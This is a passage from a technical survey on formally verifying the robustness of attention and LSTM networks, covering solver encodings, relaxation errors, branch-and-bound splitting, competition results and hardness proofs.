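The network warns a driver that the car is about to leave its lane. Its input is ten time steps covering one second, each with 14 features such as the car's speed and distance from the lane's centre. It has one layer with two heads of dimension 4, a ReLU block with 8 hidden units, and layer normalization without the division. The encoded problem had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables.

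Only the last of the ten time steps could change in the tests. The queries and keys of the other nine steps are constant, so only 8 of the 800 query-key products have two varying factors. These 8 multiply the last step's query by its own key. Another 80 products multiply a varying weight by the last step's value. The tests therefore involve very little of the interaction between varying queries and keys.

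Liao and colleagues added two tightening steps. The first computes in advance an interval for every variable, including the sparsemax weights. A weight is lowest when its own score is at its lower limit and all the other scores are at their upper limits, and highest in the opposite case. The resulting intervals were usually about a tenth as wide as $[0, 1]$.

The second step searches outward from the original input. The solver might first look for a misclassified input at distances from 0 to 0.01, then from 0.01 to 0.02, and so on. Counterexamples are often close to the original input, and the early searches have narrow intervals. If time runs out, the distances already searched still give a lower bound on the robust radius.

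The next table gives results for five inputs, with Gurobi 9.5 and a maximum distance of 0.05, measured as the sum of absolute changes. Nodes are the subproblems that the solver examined.

| Tightening | Mean seconds | Worst case, seconds | Mean nodes, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,367 | 3,603 | 9.3 |
| Intervals, without sparsemax | 1,704 | 3,605 | 5.4 |
| Intervals, with sparsemax | 950 | 2,937 | 3.1 |
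| Distance steps of 0.005 | 278 | 1,277 | 0.3 |
| Sparsemax intervals and steps of 0.005 | 297 | 1,413 | 0.5 |
| Sparsemax intervals and steps of 0.01 | 223 | 644 | 0.5 |

The best combination is about ten times as fast as no tightening. The true factor may be larger, because two of the five solves without tightening stopped at a time limit of about an hour. With five inputs, the differences between the last three rows are weak evidence of which step size is best.

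#### What the exact radii showed

Liao and colleagues compared this Transformer with a ReLU network of similar size. The Transformer was more accurate, at 98.3% against 97.5%, but their robustness was close to even. Of 60 inputs, the Transformer had the larger robust radius on 26 and the smaller one on 32, with two ties. The difference in robustness was clearer in a second test with five networks of each kind. At a radius of 0.01, the ReLU networks were robust on all 100 inputs and the Transformers on 69.

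Because these radii come from an exact encoding, the difference is not due to looser bounds for attention, which could have been the cause in a comparison based on linear bounds. However, the evidence comes from one dataset and networks with about 1,600 neurons.

Replacing softmax with sparsemax changed classification accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points in this application. But a radius computed for a sparsemax network does not apply to a softmax network, even one trained on the same data. To verify an existing language model, a solver must handle the exponential in softmax.

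### How a global solver handles the products

Several solvers, including Gurobi, search for the global optimum of a nonconvex quadratic program. According to Ploussard and colleagues, such solvers commonly combine convex relaxations, most notably McCormick envelopes, with spatial branching, which splits the interval of a continuous variable.

In outline, the solver gives each product its own variable $z$ and minimizes over the relaxation to get a lower bound. If the solution violates the original equations, the solver splits the interval of an operand and solves both parts with tighter envelopes. It discards any part whose lower bound is above the best value found so far, and stops when the overall lower bound and the best value are close enough.

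A verifier can often stop before it finds the exact minimum. If the objective is the margin of the correct class, a positive lower bound is enough to prove the property.

The solver's check that $z = xy$ needs a tolerance because computers round numbers and finitely many splits never make the envelope exact everywhere. Suppose the solver accepts errors of up to $10^{-6}$. When minimizing $t^2 + 10^{-7}$ for $t$ in $[-1, 1]$, with $z$ standing for $t^2$, it may accept $t = 0$ and $z = -10^{-6}$ and report a negative minimum, although the function is always positive.

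Such errors can add up. If a score sums 64 products, an error of $10^{-6}$ in each can shift the score by up to $8 \times 10^{-6}$ after division by $\sqrt{64}$, and later layers can enlarge the shift.

Solvers also allow a tolerance on binary variables. Suppose ten scores range from $-5$ to $5$. In the sparsemax encoding, $M_{10}^-$ is then about 89, and a solver that accepts $\zeta_{10} = 0.99999$ as 1 also accepts $\rho_{10}$ as low as about $-0.0009$. Tight intervals for the scores make the answer more accurate and faster to compute.

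### From a solver's answer to a sound certificate

The answer "violated" is easy to check by running the network on the input the solver returns and seeing whether the prediction changes. No such test exists for the answer "holds", because it depends on lower bounds that the solver computed with rounded numbers.

Ataei encountered this problem with a semidefinite solver, which optimizes over matrices. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run on small synthetic attention heads, the solver's supposed upper limit on the output was below a value that the head could reach. The largest error was $6.6 \times 10^{-4}$. A verifier that relied on these limits could have certified a false property.

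A verifier can remove this risk by recomputing the bound from the solver's dual solution. For a linear program that minimizes $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \ge b$ and $l \le x \le u$, take any vector $\lambda \ge 0$ and let $r = c - A^\top\lambda$. Every feasible $x$ then satisfies

$$c^\top x \;\ge\; \lambda^\top b + r^\top x \;\ge\; \lambda^\top b + \sum_i \min(r_i l_i,\; r_i u_i).$$

The right-hand side is a valid bound whether or not $\lambda$ is optimal, so a small error in the solver's $\lambda$ only weakens the bound slightly. For a variable in $[-10, 10]$, an error of $10^{-7}$ in its entry of $r$ weakens the bound by at most $2 \times 10^{-6}$. The calculation needs finite limits for every variable, and it must round in the direction that keeps the bound valid.

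Ataei uses a version of this bound for semidefinite programs. On GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, the safe values were typically only $2 \times 10^{-7}$ above the solver's. The safe values are valid even if the solver has not fully converged, so a looser tolerance could cut solve times by a factor of five. Ataei adds a generous allowance for rounding, but notes that this is not a rigorous proof by interval arithmetic.

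For a branching search, the verifier has to compute a safe bound for every region that the search did not split further and confirm that these regions together cover the whole input set. It also has to round the coefficients of each envelope so that no true value falls outside it. Liao and colleagues report no such checks on Gurobi's results. Their radii are exact for the encoding up to the solver's tolerances, but they are not rigorous certificates.

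### Replacing the product with flat pieces

Solvers for mixed-integer linear programs are more mature than those for nonconvex quadratic programs, which is a reason to replace each product with a piecewise-linear function and use binary variables to select the piece. Ploussard and colleagues tested when this is faster.

They divide the unit square with lines parallel to its diagonals, which gives small squares standing on a corner, with those at the border cut off. On the square with centre $(x_0, y_0)$, the product is replaced by its tangent plane $y_0 x + x_0 y - x_0 y_0$. The error is $(x - x_0)(y - y_0)$. For a subdivision of fineness $n$, it is at most $1/(16n^2)$, or

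$$\frac{w_x w_y}{16\,n^2}$$

for operand intervals of widths $w_x$ and $w_y$. With $n = 4$, this is 64 times smaller than the largest error of the McCormick envelope.

The same function can be encoded in three ways. The first uses one binary variable per square, for a total of 40 when $n = 4$. The second splits the squares into triangles and uses 64. The third writes $xy$ as $u^2 - v^2$, where $u = (x+y)/2$ and $v = (x-y)/2$, and approximates $u^2$ and $v^2$ separately, which takes only 16. In the tests, the first encoding was the fastest and the third was the slowest despite having the fewest binary variables, possibly because the errors from relaxing $u^2$ and $v^2$ add up.

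The piecewise-linear replacement helped on longer sequences in one class of problems, where each product multiplies a system's state by a change in that state, such as a reservoir's water level by the water released. For sequences of up to 48 steps, solving the quadratic program directly was faster. From 96 steps on, the open-source solver SCIP solved none of the quadratic programs within ten minutes, while HiGHS, also open-source, still solved most of the piecewise-linear versions. At 168 steps, HiGHS solved a larger share of the piecewise-linear versions than Gurobi did of the original quadratic programs.

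On 15 general quadratic problems, however, the piecewise-linear versions had about a fifth of the solve rate that SCIP had on the originals. In two cases they seemed to do as well or better, but the variables had ranges of around $10^6$, so the approximation was poor. One of these solves returned an optimum of 18,860, although the true value is about 1,200.

Attention resembles the general problems more than it resembles the reservoir. The problems that were solved successfully have products only in the objective, and their constraints are all linear. In an attention head, products determine the scores, which are then normalized and enter further products. Like the reservoir, an LSTM has a state that develops over time, but it also feeds each product into the next step.

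A piecewise-linear function is also an approximation, not a relaxation, so a verifier cannot use it directly and would have to let $z$ range over a band of $\pm\, w_x w_y/(16n^2)$ around it. For a score with 64 products and operand intervals of width 0.5, the band's half-width is about 0.008 at $n = 4$, compared with 0.5 for the McCormick envelope. This precision requires 2,560 binary variables per score, and about 1.3 million for the whole 16-token head.

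### Differences of convex functions

The identity behind the third encoding also applies to a whole score:

$$q \cdot k = \tfrac14 \lVert q + k \rVert^2 - \tfrac14 \lVert q - k \rVert^2.$$

Both squared lengths are convex functions, so all the nonconvexity comes from subtracting one from the other. Chen and Cannon (2026), in *Successive Convex Optimization for Transformer Encoder Model Predictive Control*, use this to control a system whose behaviour a Transformer predicts. At every time step, their controller chooses the inputs that bring the predicted outputs closest to a target.

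Replacing the second square with its tangent at a point $(q_0, k_0)$ gives an upper bound on the score. The tangent lies below the square, so subtracting it gives a larger number. The gap is

$$\tfrac14 \big\lVert (q - k) - (q_0 - k_0) \big\rVert^2,$$

which is zero at the chosen point and grows quadratically away from it. Replacing the first square instead gives a lower bound. Chen and Cannon treat the products of weights and values in the same way, and derive similar bounds for the softmax. They solve the resulting convex problem, move the tangents to its solution and repeat.

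They tested the method on the water level in the second of two connected tanks, using a single attention head that reads 8 past and 20 future time steps. The search converged after about three rounds. With a horizon of 20 steps, it averaged 0.075 seconds and had a tracking error of 0.130, compared with 0.355 for a standard local solver. At 40 steps, the average time rose to 5.2 seconds.

The method converges to a local optimum, so it does not prove that no better input exists. A verifier could use it to search for counterexamples but not to rule them out, because of the shape of the bounds. The upper bound is convex and the lower bound concave, so requiring the upper bound to stay below a limit is a convex constraint. Every input that satisfies this constraint also satisfies the true limit. But the constraint also rejects some inputs that satisfy the true limit, and a verifier must not leave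 out any input.

A relaxation needs the opposite shapes, a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound, which the identity can supply with chords instead of tangents. A chord lies above its square, so replacing the subtracted square with its chord gives the lower bound, and replacing the added square gives the upper bound. For one product with operand radii $r_x$ and $r_y$, the largest error is $(r_x + r_y)^2/4$, which equals McCormick's $r_x r_y$ if the radii are the same and exceeds it otherwise. For an attention weight of radius 0.05 and a value of radius 2, the largest error is 1.05, compared with 0.1 for McCormick. Scaling the operands to equal radii first removes this disadvantage, but the bounds still cannot be tighter than the McCormick envelope at any point, because the envelope is the convex hull.

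### The size of head that global solvers have handled

By 2026, a global solver could also handle the softmax itself. Ataei used Gurobi 13 to compute reference values for synthetic heads, with the softmax in the form

$$t_j = s_j - \tau, \qquad a_j = e^{t_j}, \qquad \sum_j a_j = 1,$$

where $\tau$ is now the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. This form needs no division. The solver treats the exponential as a nonlinear constraint and splits the range of $t_j$ as it splits the operands of a product.

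The heads had tokens of dimension 8, keys and values of dimension 4, and two to four keys. Ataei examined one query position at a time, so the largest heads had just 16 query-key products. He allowed 300 seconds per solve for perturbation radii up to 0.2 and 90 seconds for larger ones. The target relative gap between the solver's two bounds was $10^{-6}$, and when a solve ran out of time, Ataei used only the bounds.

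Liao and colleagues solved a larger network in 2022, with ten tokens and two heads, but varied only one token. In Ataei's heads, the query could vary together with the keys, the case that is NP-hard over boxes. Neither study looked for the largest head a solver can handle, so these sizes are not a proven limit, but they are far below the 32,768 products of a 16-token head with keys and values of dimension 64. For the heads of GPT-2, Ataei computed the exact values with a special method that requires a fixed query, not with a global solver.

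## Splitting the ranges of the multiplied variables, 2023 to 2026

Global solvers tighten their relaxations by splitting an operand's interval, but they must solve an optimization problem for each part. GenBaB, a verifier from 2023, combines the same kind of splitting with linear bound propagation, which can process many parts at once on a graphics processor. This made it practical to split operands in networks much larger than the attention heads that global solvers have handled.

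### What a split gains

Suppose a verifier cuts the interval of $x$ into $n$ equal parts. Each part is a box with widths $w_x/n$ and $w_y$, so the largest gap of the McCormick envelope falls from $w_x w_y/4$ to

$$\frac{w_x w_y}{4n}.$$

Splitting $y$ instead gives the same result. With $n_1$ parts for $x$ and $n_2$ for $y$, the gap is $w_x w_y/(4 n_1 n_2)$, so for a single product it depends only on the total number of boxes, $n_1 n_2$.

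If both widths are 2, the gap without splitting is 1, and a tolerance of 0.01 requires 100 parts. A verifier that repeatedly halves every part needs seven rounds, which produce 128 parts. Further splitting shrinks the gap but never brings it to zero. For a ReLU with input in $[-1, 1]$, the smallest convex relaxation has an error of up to 0.5, but splitting the input range once at zero removes it.

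The number of combinations of parts grows exponentially with the number of ranges split. With 100 parts per product, two products without a common operand need 10,000 combinations, and 1,000 such products need $10^{2000}$. Attention is slightly easier because each query entry appears in one product per key, so splitting its range tightens several products. In a head with 16 tokens and keys of dimension 64, splitting the ranges of the 1,024 query entries tightens all 16,384 score products, but 100 parts per entry still give $10^{2048}$ combinations. A verifier therefore has to find the few splits that improve the bound most and stop splitting a part as soon as its bound is positive.

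If the operands depend on the same input, it can be better to cut the input's range. In the earlier example, $q = 1 + t$ and $k = 2 + t$, with $t$ in $[-1, 1]$. The true minimum of $qk - 3t$ is 2, but the best mixture of McCormick's lower planes gives a lower bound of only 1. The table shows how one cut changes this bound. For each cut, the bound is the same on both sides.

| Cut | Intervals of $q$ and $k$ below the cut | Lower bound on $qk - 3t$ |
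|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 2] and [1, 3] | 1 |
| $q$ at 1 | [0, 1] and [1, 3] | 1.67 |
| $k$ at 2 | [0, 2] and [1, 2] | 1.67 |
| $t$ at 0 | [0, 1] and [1, 2] | 2 |

Halving the range of $t$ narrows both operands, so the largest gap falls to a quarter with only two parts. This works well for networks with a few inputs, but a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each once would create $2^{3072}$ parts. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split variables inside the network.

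### How GenBaB searches

Shi and colleagues presented GenBaB at a workshop in 2023 and at TACAS, a conference on verification tools, in 2025. It represents the network as a graph whose nodes are operations, including products and divisions. It can split the range of any variable that enters a nonlinear operation. In an LSTM, where the forget gate is multiplied by the cell state, GenBaB can split either one. The cell state also enters a tanh, so splitting its range tightens the bounds on both the product and the tanh.

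GenBaB first tries to prove the property without splitting. For each product, it mixes McCormick's two lower planes into one and his two upper planes into another, adjusting the mixing weights to improve the final bound, as BuFFeT later did for attention. If this fails, it chooses a variable and a point at which to cut its range, then bounds both parts. It discards every part with a positive lower bound and keeps splitting the rest until none are left or time runs out.

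The inequality that defines a part can also tighten the bounds on that part. Where $q \le p$, the term $\mu(q - p)$ is at most zero for any $\mu \ge 0$, so adding it to the margin never raises the margin. Any lower bound on the sum is therefore also a lower bound on the margin. With a good choice of $\mu$, this bound is higher than one computed without the inequality.

To save time, GenBaB narrows only the interval of the variable it has split. Splitting a query entry does not narrow the key entries that depend on the same input or shrink the boxes for products in later layers, so splitting helps less than it could.

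#### Choosing the variable

Computing the new bound for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. Splitting a variable $v$ changes only the linear bounds of the operations that use $v$ directly. The verifier recomputes those bounds for each part and combines them with stored results for the rest of the network to get a lower bound on the margin, $Av + c$. It then replaces $v$ with linear bounds in terms of the network's input, which it stored during the first attempt, so it doesn't have to go through the layers in between.

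Shi and colleagues call this heuristic Bound Propagation with Shortcuts. An older heuristic for ReLU networks stops before it reaches the input and drops the term $Av$. On a network with four layers of 100 sine units, GenBaB verified 56 of 100 images with the new heuristic and 9 with an extended version of the older one. On a sigmoid network of the same size, it verified 57 and 34. These feedforward networks contain no products of variables, so the comparison does not measure how well the heuristic chooses between operands.

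Ataei's conic method for attention also branches, but it splits the intervals of whole scores.

#### Choosing the cutting point

A ReLU has only one sensible cutting point, but the best point for a curved function can vary with the interval. GenBaB scores a cut by the total area between the upper and lower bounds on both sides of it, or the total volume for a function of two variables. Before verification, it finds the best points for a grid of intervals and saves them in a table. During the search, it uses the entry for the closest interval. Building the table took about 12 to 13 minutes for an LSTM or a vision Transformer, and each model needs only one table.

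For a product alone, the table is unnecessary, because the best point by this measure is always the middle. The volume between McCormick's planes on a box with widths $w_1$ and $w_y$ is $(w_1 w_y)^2/2$. Cutting $w_x$ into $w_1$ and $w_2$ therefore leaves a total volume of

$$\tfrac12\,w_y^2\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2),$$

which is smallest when $w_1 = w_2$. The table can help only if the operand also enters another nonlinear function, as the LSTM's cell state does.

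### What splitting achieved

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on LSTMs and on vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a time limit of 300 seconds per instance. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), they removed images that basic linear bounds could verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample.

They also tested GenBaB on AC optimal power flow, a problem from power-grid planning. A neural network takes the power demands as input and outputs a plan for running the power plants, and further operations compute how far the plan violates physical constraints. These operations, which include products, squares and sines, are part of the graph that GenBaB verifies.

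The "possible" column in the next table gives the number of instances with no known counterexample. The specialized verifiers are Prover for the LSTMs and DeepT for the vision Transformers.

| Network | Possible | Specialized verifier | No splitting | ReLU splits only | All splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, MNIST, 7 steps, 32 units | 98 | 63 | 82 | no ReLUs | 84 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 32 units | 100 | 8 | 16 | no ReLUs | 20 |
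| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 64 units | 100 | 3 | 9 | no ReLUs | 14 |
| Vision Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| Vision Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| Vision Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| Vision Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| Power flow | 22 | not tested | 16 | 21 | 22 |

Across the four vision Transformers, splitting raised the number of verified instances from 22 to 242 out of 300. Splitting only the ReLUs verified 235, so the large gains on attention networks come almost entirely from splitting activations in their feed-forward layers. The remaining 7 instances required splits on other operations, which include exponentials and divisions as well as products. On the power-flow problem, ReLU splits account for five of the six additional proofs.

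One likely reason is that products have smaller relaxation errors than ReLUs when the input ranges are narrow. A ReLU whose input lies in $[-r, r]$ has an error of up to $r/2$, while a product of two operands whose ranges have radius $r$ has an error of up to $r^2$. With $r = 0.1$, splitting the ReLU removes an error of 0.05, while halving the range of one operand reduces the product's error from 0.01 to 0.005. Products could still be responsible for some of the 58 instances that GenBaB left undecided, because splitting reduces their error slowly.

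The LSTMs contain no ReLUs, and splitting verified only two to five more instances on each. The results do not separate splits on the inputs of sigmoids and tanhs from splits on the operands of products. On the sigmoid network with four layers of 100 units, which has no products, splitting raised the number of verified images from 28 to 58. The small gains on LSTMs are therefore weak evidence that splitting operands helps. GenBaB had most of its advantage over Prover before any splitting.

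### Attention in the verification competitions

In the annual competition VNN-COMP, the organizers run verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) rank seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again, against twelve other tools. These overall rankings are weak evidence of how well the tools handle products, because most of the benchmarks are ReLU networks.

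Three of the 2026 benchmarks are more informative. One contains two small vision Transformers with two and three layers, three heads each and about 70,000 parameters. They use batch normalization, which is linear after training, so the verifier avoids the division in layer normalization. Each pixel may change by up to 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and left out instances that basic linear bounds could verify or for which a strong attack found a counterexample.

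Another benchmark is a larger version of the power-flow problem. The third checks image generators, some of which contain vision Transformers. These generators have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges directly. The table gives the number of instances each tool solved, counting both proofs and valid counterexamples.

| Tool | Vision Transformers (200) | Power flow (69) | Image generators (21) |
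|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 68 | 20 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 66 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 40 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 48 | 16 |
| n2v | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| ACT | 200 | not entered | not entered |

Each vision Transformer instance had a time limit of 100 seconds. The limits averaged 10 minutes for power flow and 17 minutes for the image generators. Vibecheck, which came second overall, is a new branch-and-bound tool that its developers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

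ACT's perfect score on the vision Transformers needs independent confirmation. Under the competition's rules, a tool that falsely claims a property holds loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. No tool found one for this benchmark, so a program that always answered "holds" would also have scored 200. According to its description, the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark of ReLU networks, ACT proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. The organizers also counted ten incorrect or unsupported answers from ACT on other benchmarks. All 200 properties may still be true, since the attack used to select them found no counterexample either.

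The competition also included SuperSimple, a baseline that optimizes linear bounds but never splits. It proved 17 power flow properties, compared with 62 for α,β-CROWN, and solved no vision Transformer instances. These results are consistent with the gains Shi and colleagues measured, although SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may account for part of the difference.

Ladner and colleagues' overview of the benchmark networks lists no LSTM, GRU or gated feed-forward layer, so the competition does not yet compare tools on the products in these layers.

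### Instances with a known answer

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of unconfirmed answers by constructing networks whose robustness they can prove by hand. Two of their constructions use attention.

One of them is based on linear attention, which replaces the exponential of a score with an inner product. If $\phi$ is a function with non-negative outputs, the weight of token $j$ for query $i$ is

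$$a_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_l w_{il}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \phi(q_i) \cdot \phi(k_j).$$

A verifier still has to handle a product of two variables in every $w_{ij}$, a division, and another product when the weight multiplies a value.

The construction makes one key dominate for each query. Throughout the allowed region, that key's $w_{ij}$ is at least $\rho$ times the sum of all the others, so its share of the attention is at least $\rho/(1+\rho)$. For $\rho = 9$, this is 90%. The output then stays close to the value vector of the dominant key. If each entry of the input may change by $\epsilon$, one row of the output changes by at most

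$$\frac{2}{1+\rho}\,D + \Big(1 + \frac{2}{1+\rho}\Big)\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{d}\,\lVert W_V\rVert.$$

Here $D$ is the largest distance between the dominant key's value vector and any other, $d$ is the dimension of a token, and $\lVert W_V\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the value matrix can stretch a vector. With $\rho = 9$, $D = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$, $d = 16$ and $\lVert W_V\rVert = 1$, the limit is 0.248. For four tokens, the whole output changes by at most twice that, or 0.496. If each class score changes by no more than the output does, the margin between two classes falls by at most 0.992, so an initial margin of 1 guarantees robustness.

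This proof never relaxes a product. It relies on the weights being non-negative and summing to one, a constraint that per-operation relaxations discard.

The construction for softmax attention is similar. It keeps the highest score in each row the highest throughout the allowed region, limits how far the output can move, and gives the network a margin too large for this movement to remove.

A third construction uses a polynomial network, whose activation functions are powers such as squares. The construction places the original input just far enough from the decision boundary that the whole allowed region lies on one side, and a separate check confirms that no other piece of the boundary enters the region.

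Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on a 32-core server with a time limit of 600 seconds. The table shows how many instances each tool solved, with its average time in brackets.

| Construction | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention (18) | 18 (96 s) | 18 (70 s) | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Softmax attention (17) | 17 (138 s) | 17 (140 s) | 17 (6 s) | unsupported | unsupported |
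| Polynomial network (22) | 16 (111 s) | 11 (140 s) | 0 (360 s) | unsupported | unsupported |

Every failure on attention happened because the tool did not support the network's operations. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, was more than 20 times as fast as the other two tools on softmax attention but could not read the linear version. Each tool solved every instance of the attention constructions it supported, so these tests do not show at what size or margin the tools would fail.

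The polynomial networks were harder. At least some of NeuralSAT's 11 failures on these networks were not timeouts, because 11 timeouts would have raised its average time well above 140 seconds. Across the whole test suite, several tools also reported counterexamples to properties that provably hold. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. For example, some tools gave the wrong answer for ReLU networks when the perturbation was 99.9% of the largest safe one.

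The distance to the decision boundary determines how much splitting a polynomial network requires. If the relaxation error is $G$ before splitting and falls to $G/n$ with $n$ parts, proving a margin of $m$ requires more than $G/m$ parts. With $G = 1$, a margin of 0.1 requires more than 10 parts and a margin of 0.001 requires more than 1,000, even if only one product contributes to the error.

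## Why query-key products make attention hard to certify, and relaxations that treat products jointly

Verifiers that optimize their planes, like that of Liu and colleagues, or split the operands' ranges still bound each product separately. Ataei analyses how much precision this loses in attention and proposes a relaxation that bounds all the products in a head together. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) separately proves one of his results, which concerns scores that vary independently. The hardness results, error bounds and GPT-2 measurements rest on his single-author preprint.

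For one head, one query position and one fixed direction in the head's output, each token $j$ has a scalar value $h_j$, and the output along that direction is $\sum_j a_j h_j$, where $a_j$ are the attention weights. The verifier must compute the largest output over all allowed tokens, and the difficulty depends on which quantities vary.

### Scores that vary independently

Suppose the values are fixed and each score can lie anywhere in its own interval. Although the softmax couples all the tokens, the verifier can find the worst case by sorting them by value. The slope of the output with respect to score $s_j$ is the attention weight $a_j$ times the amount by which the value $h_j$ exceeds the output, so raising a score moves the output towards that token's value. At the maximum, tokens with values above the output therefore have their highest scores, and tokens with values below it have their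 lowest. For $n$ tokens, the verifier only has to compare $n + 1$ candidates, in which the top $0, 1, \ldots, n$ tokens have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest.

For three tokens with values 10, 5 and 0 and scores in $[-1, 1]$, the four candidates give outputs of 5, 8.40, 7.02 and 5, so the maximum is 8.40. Bounding each weight separately allows weights up to 0.79 and gives an upper bound of 11.8, which is higher than any of the values. Also requiring the weights to sum to one lowers this bound to 8.62.

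Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method that knows only the values and the score intervals can give a tighter bound, because some combination of scores within those intervals reaches the bound. They built the sorting step into a CROWN-style verifier, Vertex-CROWN, and tested it on models with a single attention block. The next table shows the percentage of instances that each verifier certified, where α-CROWN is the version of CROWN that optimizes its slopes.

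| Test | CROWN | α-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with splitting | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, dimension 16, radius 0.05 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| 4 tokens, dimension 32, radius 0.03 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
| Residual attention block, radius 0.03 | 31.3 | 41.0 | not tested | 33.7 |
| Residual attention block, radius 0.05 | 0 | 6.7 | not tested | 16.3 |

The first two rows contain only 24 instances each. Vertex-CROWN took less than 0.1 seconds per instance, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN and about 270 to 400 seconds for the splitting verifier. On a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Vertex-CROWN raised the certified share from CROWN's 20.3% to 77.8% at radius 0.03. For all ten digits, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9% at radius 0.02.

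Solving the softmax exactly still leaves other errors. On very small single-row examples, about three quarters of the remaining error came from the bounds on the values and the rest from treating the scores as independent.

A token's score and value usually depend on the same input. Suppose a head attends to two tokens. One has a fixed score of 0 and a fixed value of 0. The other has score $t$ and value $2 - t$, where $t$ is an input in $[-1, 1]$. The output is $(2 - t)/(1 + e^{-t})$, whose maximum is exactly 1, at $t = 0$. A verifier that uses only the score interval $[-1, 1]$ and the value interval $[1, 3]$ gets a bound of 2.19, because it combines the highest score, which requires $t = 1$, with the highest value, which requires $t = -1$. The intervals alone allow no tighter bound, since a token whose score and value varied independently over them would reach 2.19. Ataei uses a similar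 example to show that a more accurate bound must connect the scores with the values.

### Fixed queries and lists of words

If the query does not vary, Ataei shows how to compute the exact worst case in polynomial time. Each token's score and value then depend on that token alone. The output can reach a number $\lambda$ exactly when some allowed input satisfies

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) \ge 0.$$

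Each term involves one token, so the verifier can maximize the terms separately. The sum of these maxima falls as $\lambda$ rises and is zero exactly when $\lambda$ equals the worst-case value, so the verifier can find that value by searching over $\lambda$ alone. In the two-token example, the fixed token contributes $-\lambda$ and the other contributes the maximum of $e^t(2 - t - \lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1$ this maximum is 1, so the sum is zero and the worst case is 1.

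A token's possible pairs of score and value fill a polygon if the token varies in a box, and an ellipse if it varies in an ellipsoid. In both cases, the verifier only has to check a limited number of points on the boundary. On GPT-2, the check took a median of 0.13 seconds per head.

The same method works when each token comes from a list of candidates, such as synonyms, even if the query also varies. The verifier solves one fixed-query problem for each candidate query and takes the largest result. With 20 words and 8 candidates for each, it covers about $10^{18}$ inputs by solving 8 problems with about 1,200 scores in total. The method is practical only for heads in the first layer, because tokens in deeper layers don't have short lists of possible values.

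### A query and a key that vary together

Finding the worst case for attention is NP-hard when a query and a key both vary within boxes, even with two tokens and fixed values. The proof uses max-cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The same problem makes a bilinear feed-forward layer hard to bound over a box.

To see how attention can encode this problem, let the key contain an entry $x_i$ in $[-1, 1]$ for each node, and the query an entry $y_e$ in $[-1, 1]$ for each edge. With suitable weights, the score between them is

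$$s = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{e = (i,j)} y_e\,(x_i - x_j),$$

where $T$ is twice the number of edges. The best choice for $y_e$ is the sign of $x_i - x_j$, which turns each term into $|x_i - x_j|$. At the maximum, every $x_i$ can be $-1$ or $1$, so an edge adds 2 if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise. Let the key have value 1, and the query token value 0 and a score of 0 with itself. The output is then the sigmoid of $s$, which increases with $s$.

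For a triangle, $T = 6$. At most two of its three edges can run between the groups, so the largest score is $4/6$ and the largest output is 0.66. An output of 0.73 would require all three edges to run between the groups. A verifier that could always decide whether the output reaches a given threshold would therefore solve the graph problem for any graph. Ataei applies the same principle using a matrix with two rows per edge instead of one. The number of tokens stays at two, but the number of entries in each token grows with the graph.

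Approximating the worst case is also hard. Ataei proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always return an upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by at most 1/200 of the output's range. This holds for heads whose score between the two tokens spans a range of length between 1.12 and 2. He obtains such heads by dividing the score by an estimate of its maximum instead of by $T$. With an upper bound this accurate, one could compute the size of the best division of the graph to within a factor of 17/16, which is already known to be NP-hard.

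The theorem is about the hardest heads of this kind, and trained heads may be easier. It also leaves open whether a fast method could always come within, say, 5% of the range.

Both hardness proofs depend on the corners of the boxes. If two tokens lie in balls centred at zero and the values are fixed, the largest score is the product of the two radii and the largest singular value of the score matrix, which is easy to compute. Ataei leaves the complexity open for balls with more keys or with varying values. His tests on GPT-2 use balls, so the hardness theorems do not directly apply to those tests.

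| What varies | Finding the worst case |
|---|---|
| Scores in a box, values fixed | sorting |
| Keys and values in boxes or ellipsoids, query fixed | polynomial time |
| Every token, each from a short list | polynomial time |
| A query and a key in boxes | NP-hard |
| Two tokens in centred balls, values fixed | polynomial time |
| A query and several keys in balls | open |

### Why the errors of separate product bounds add up

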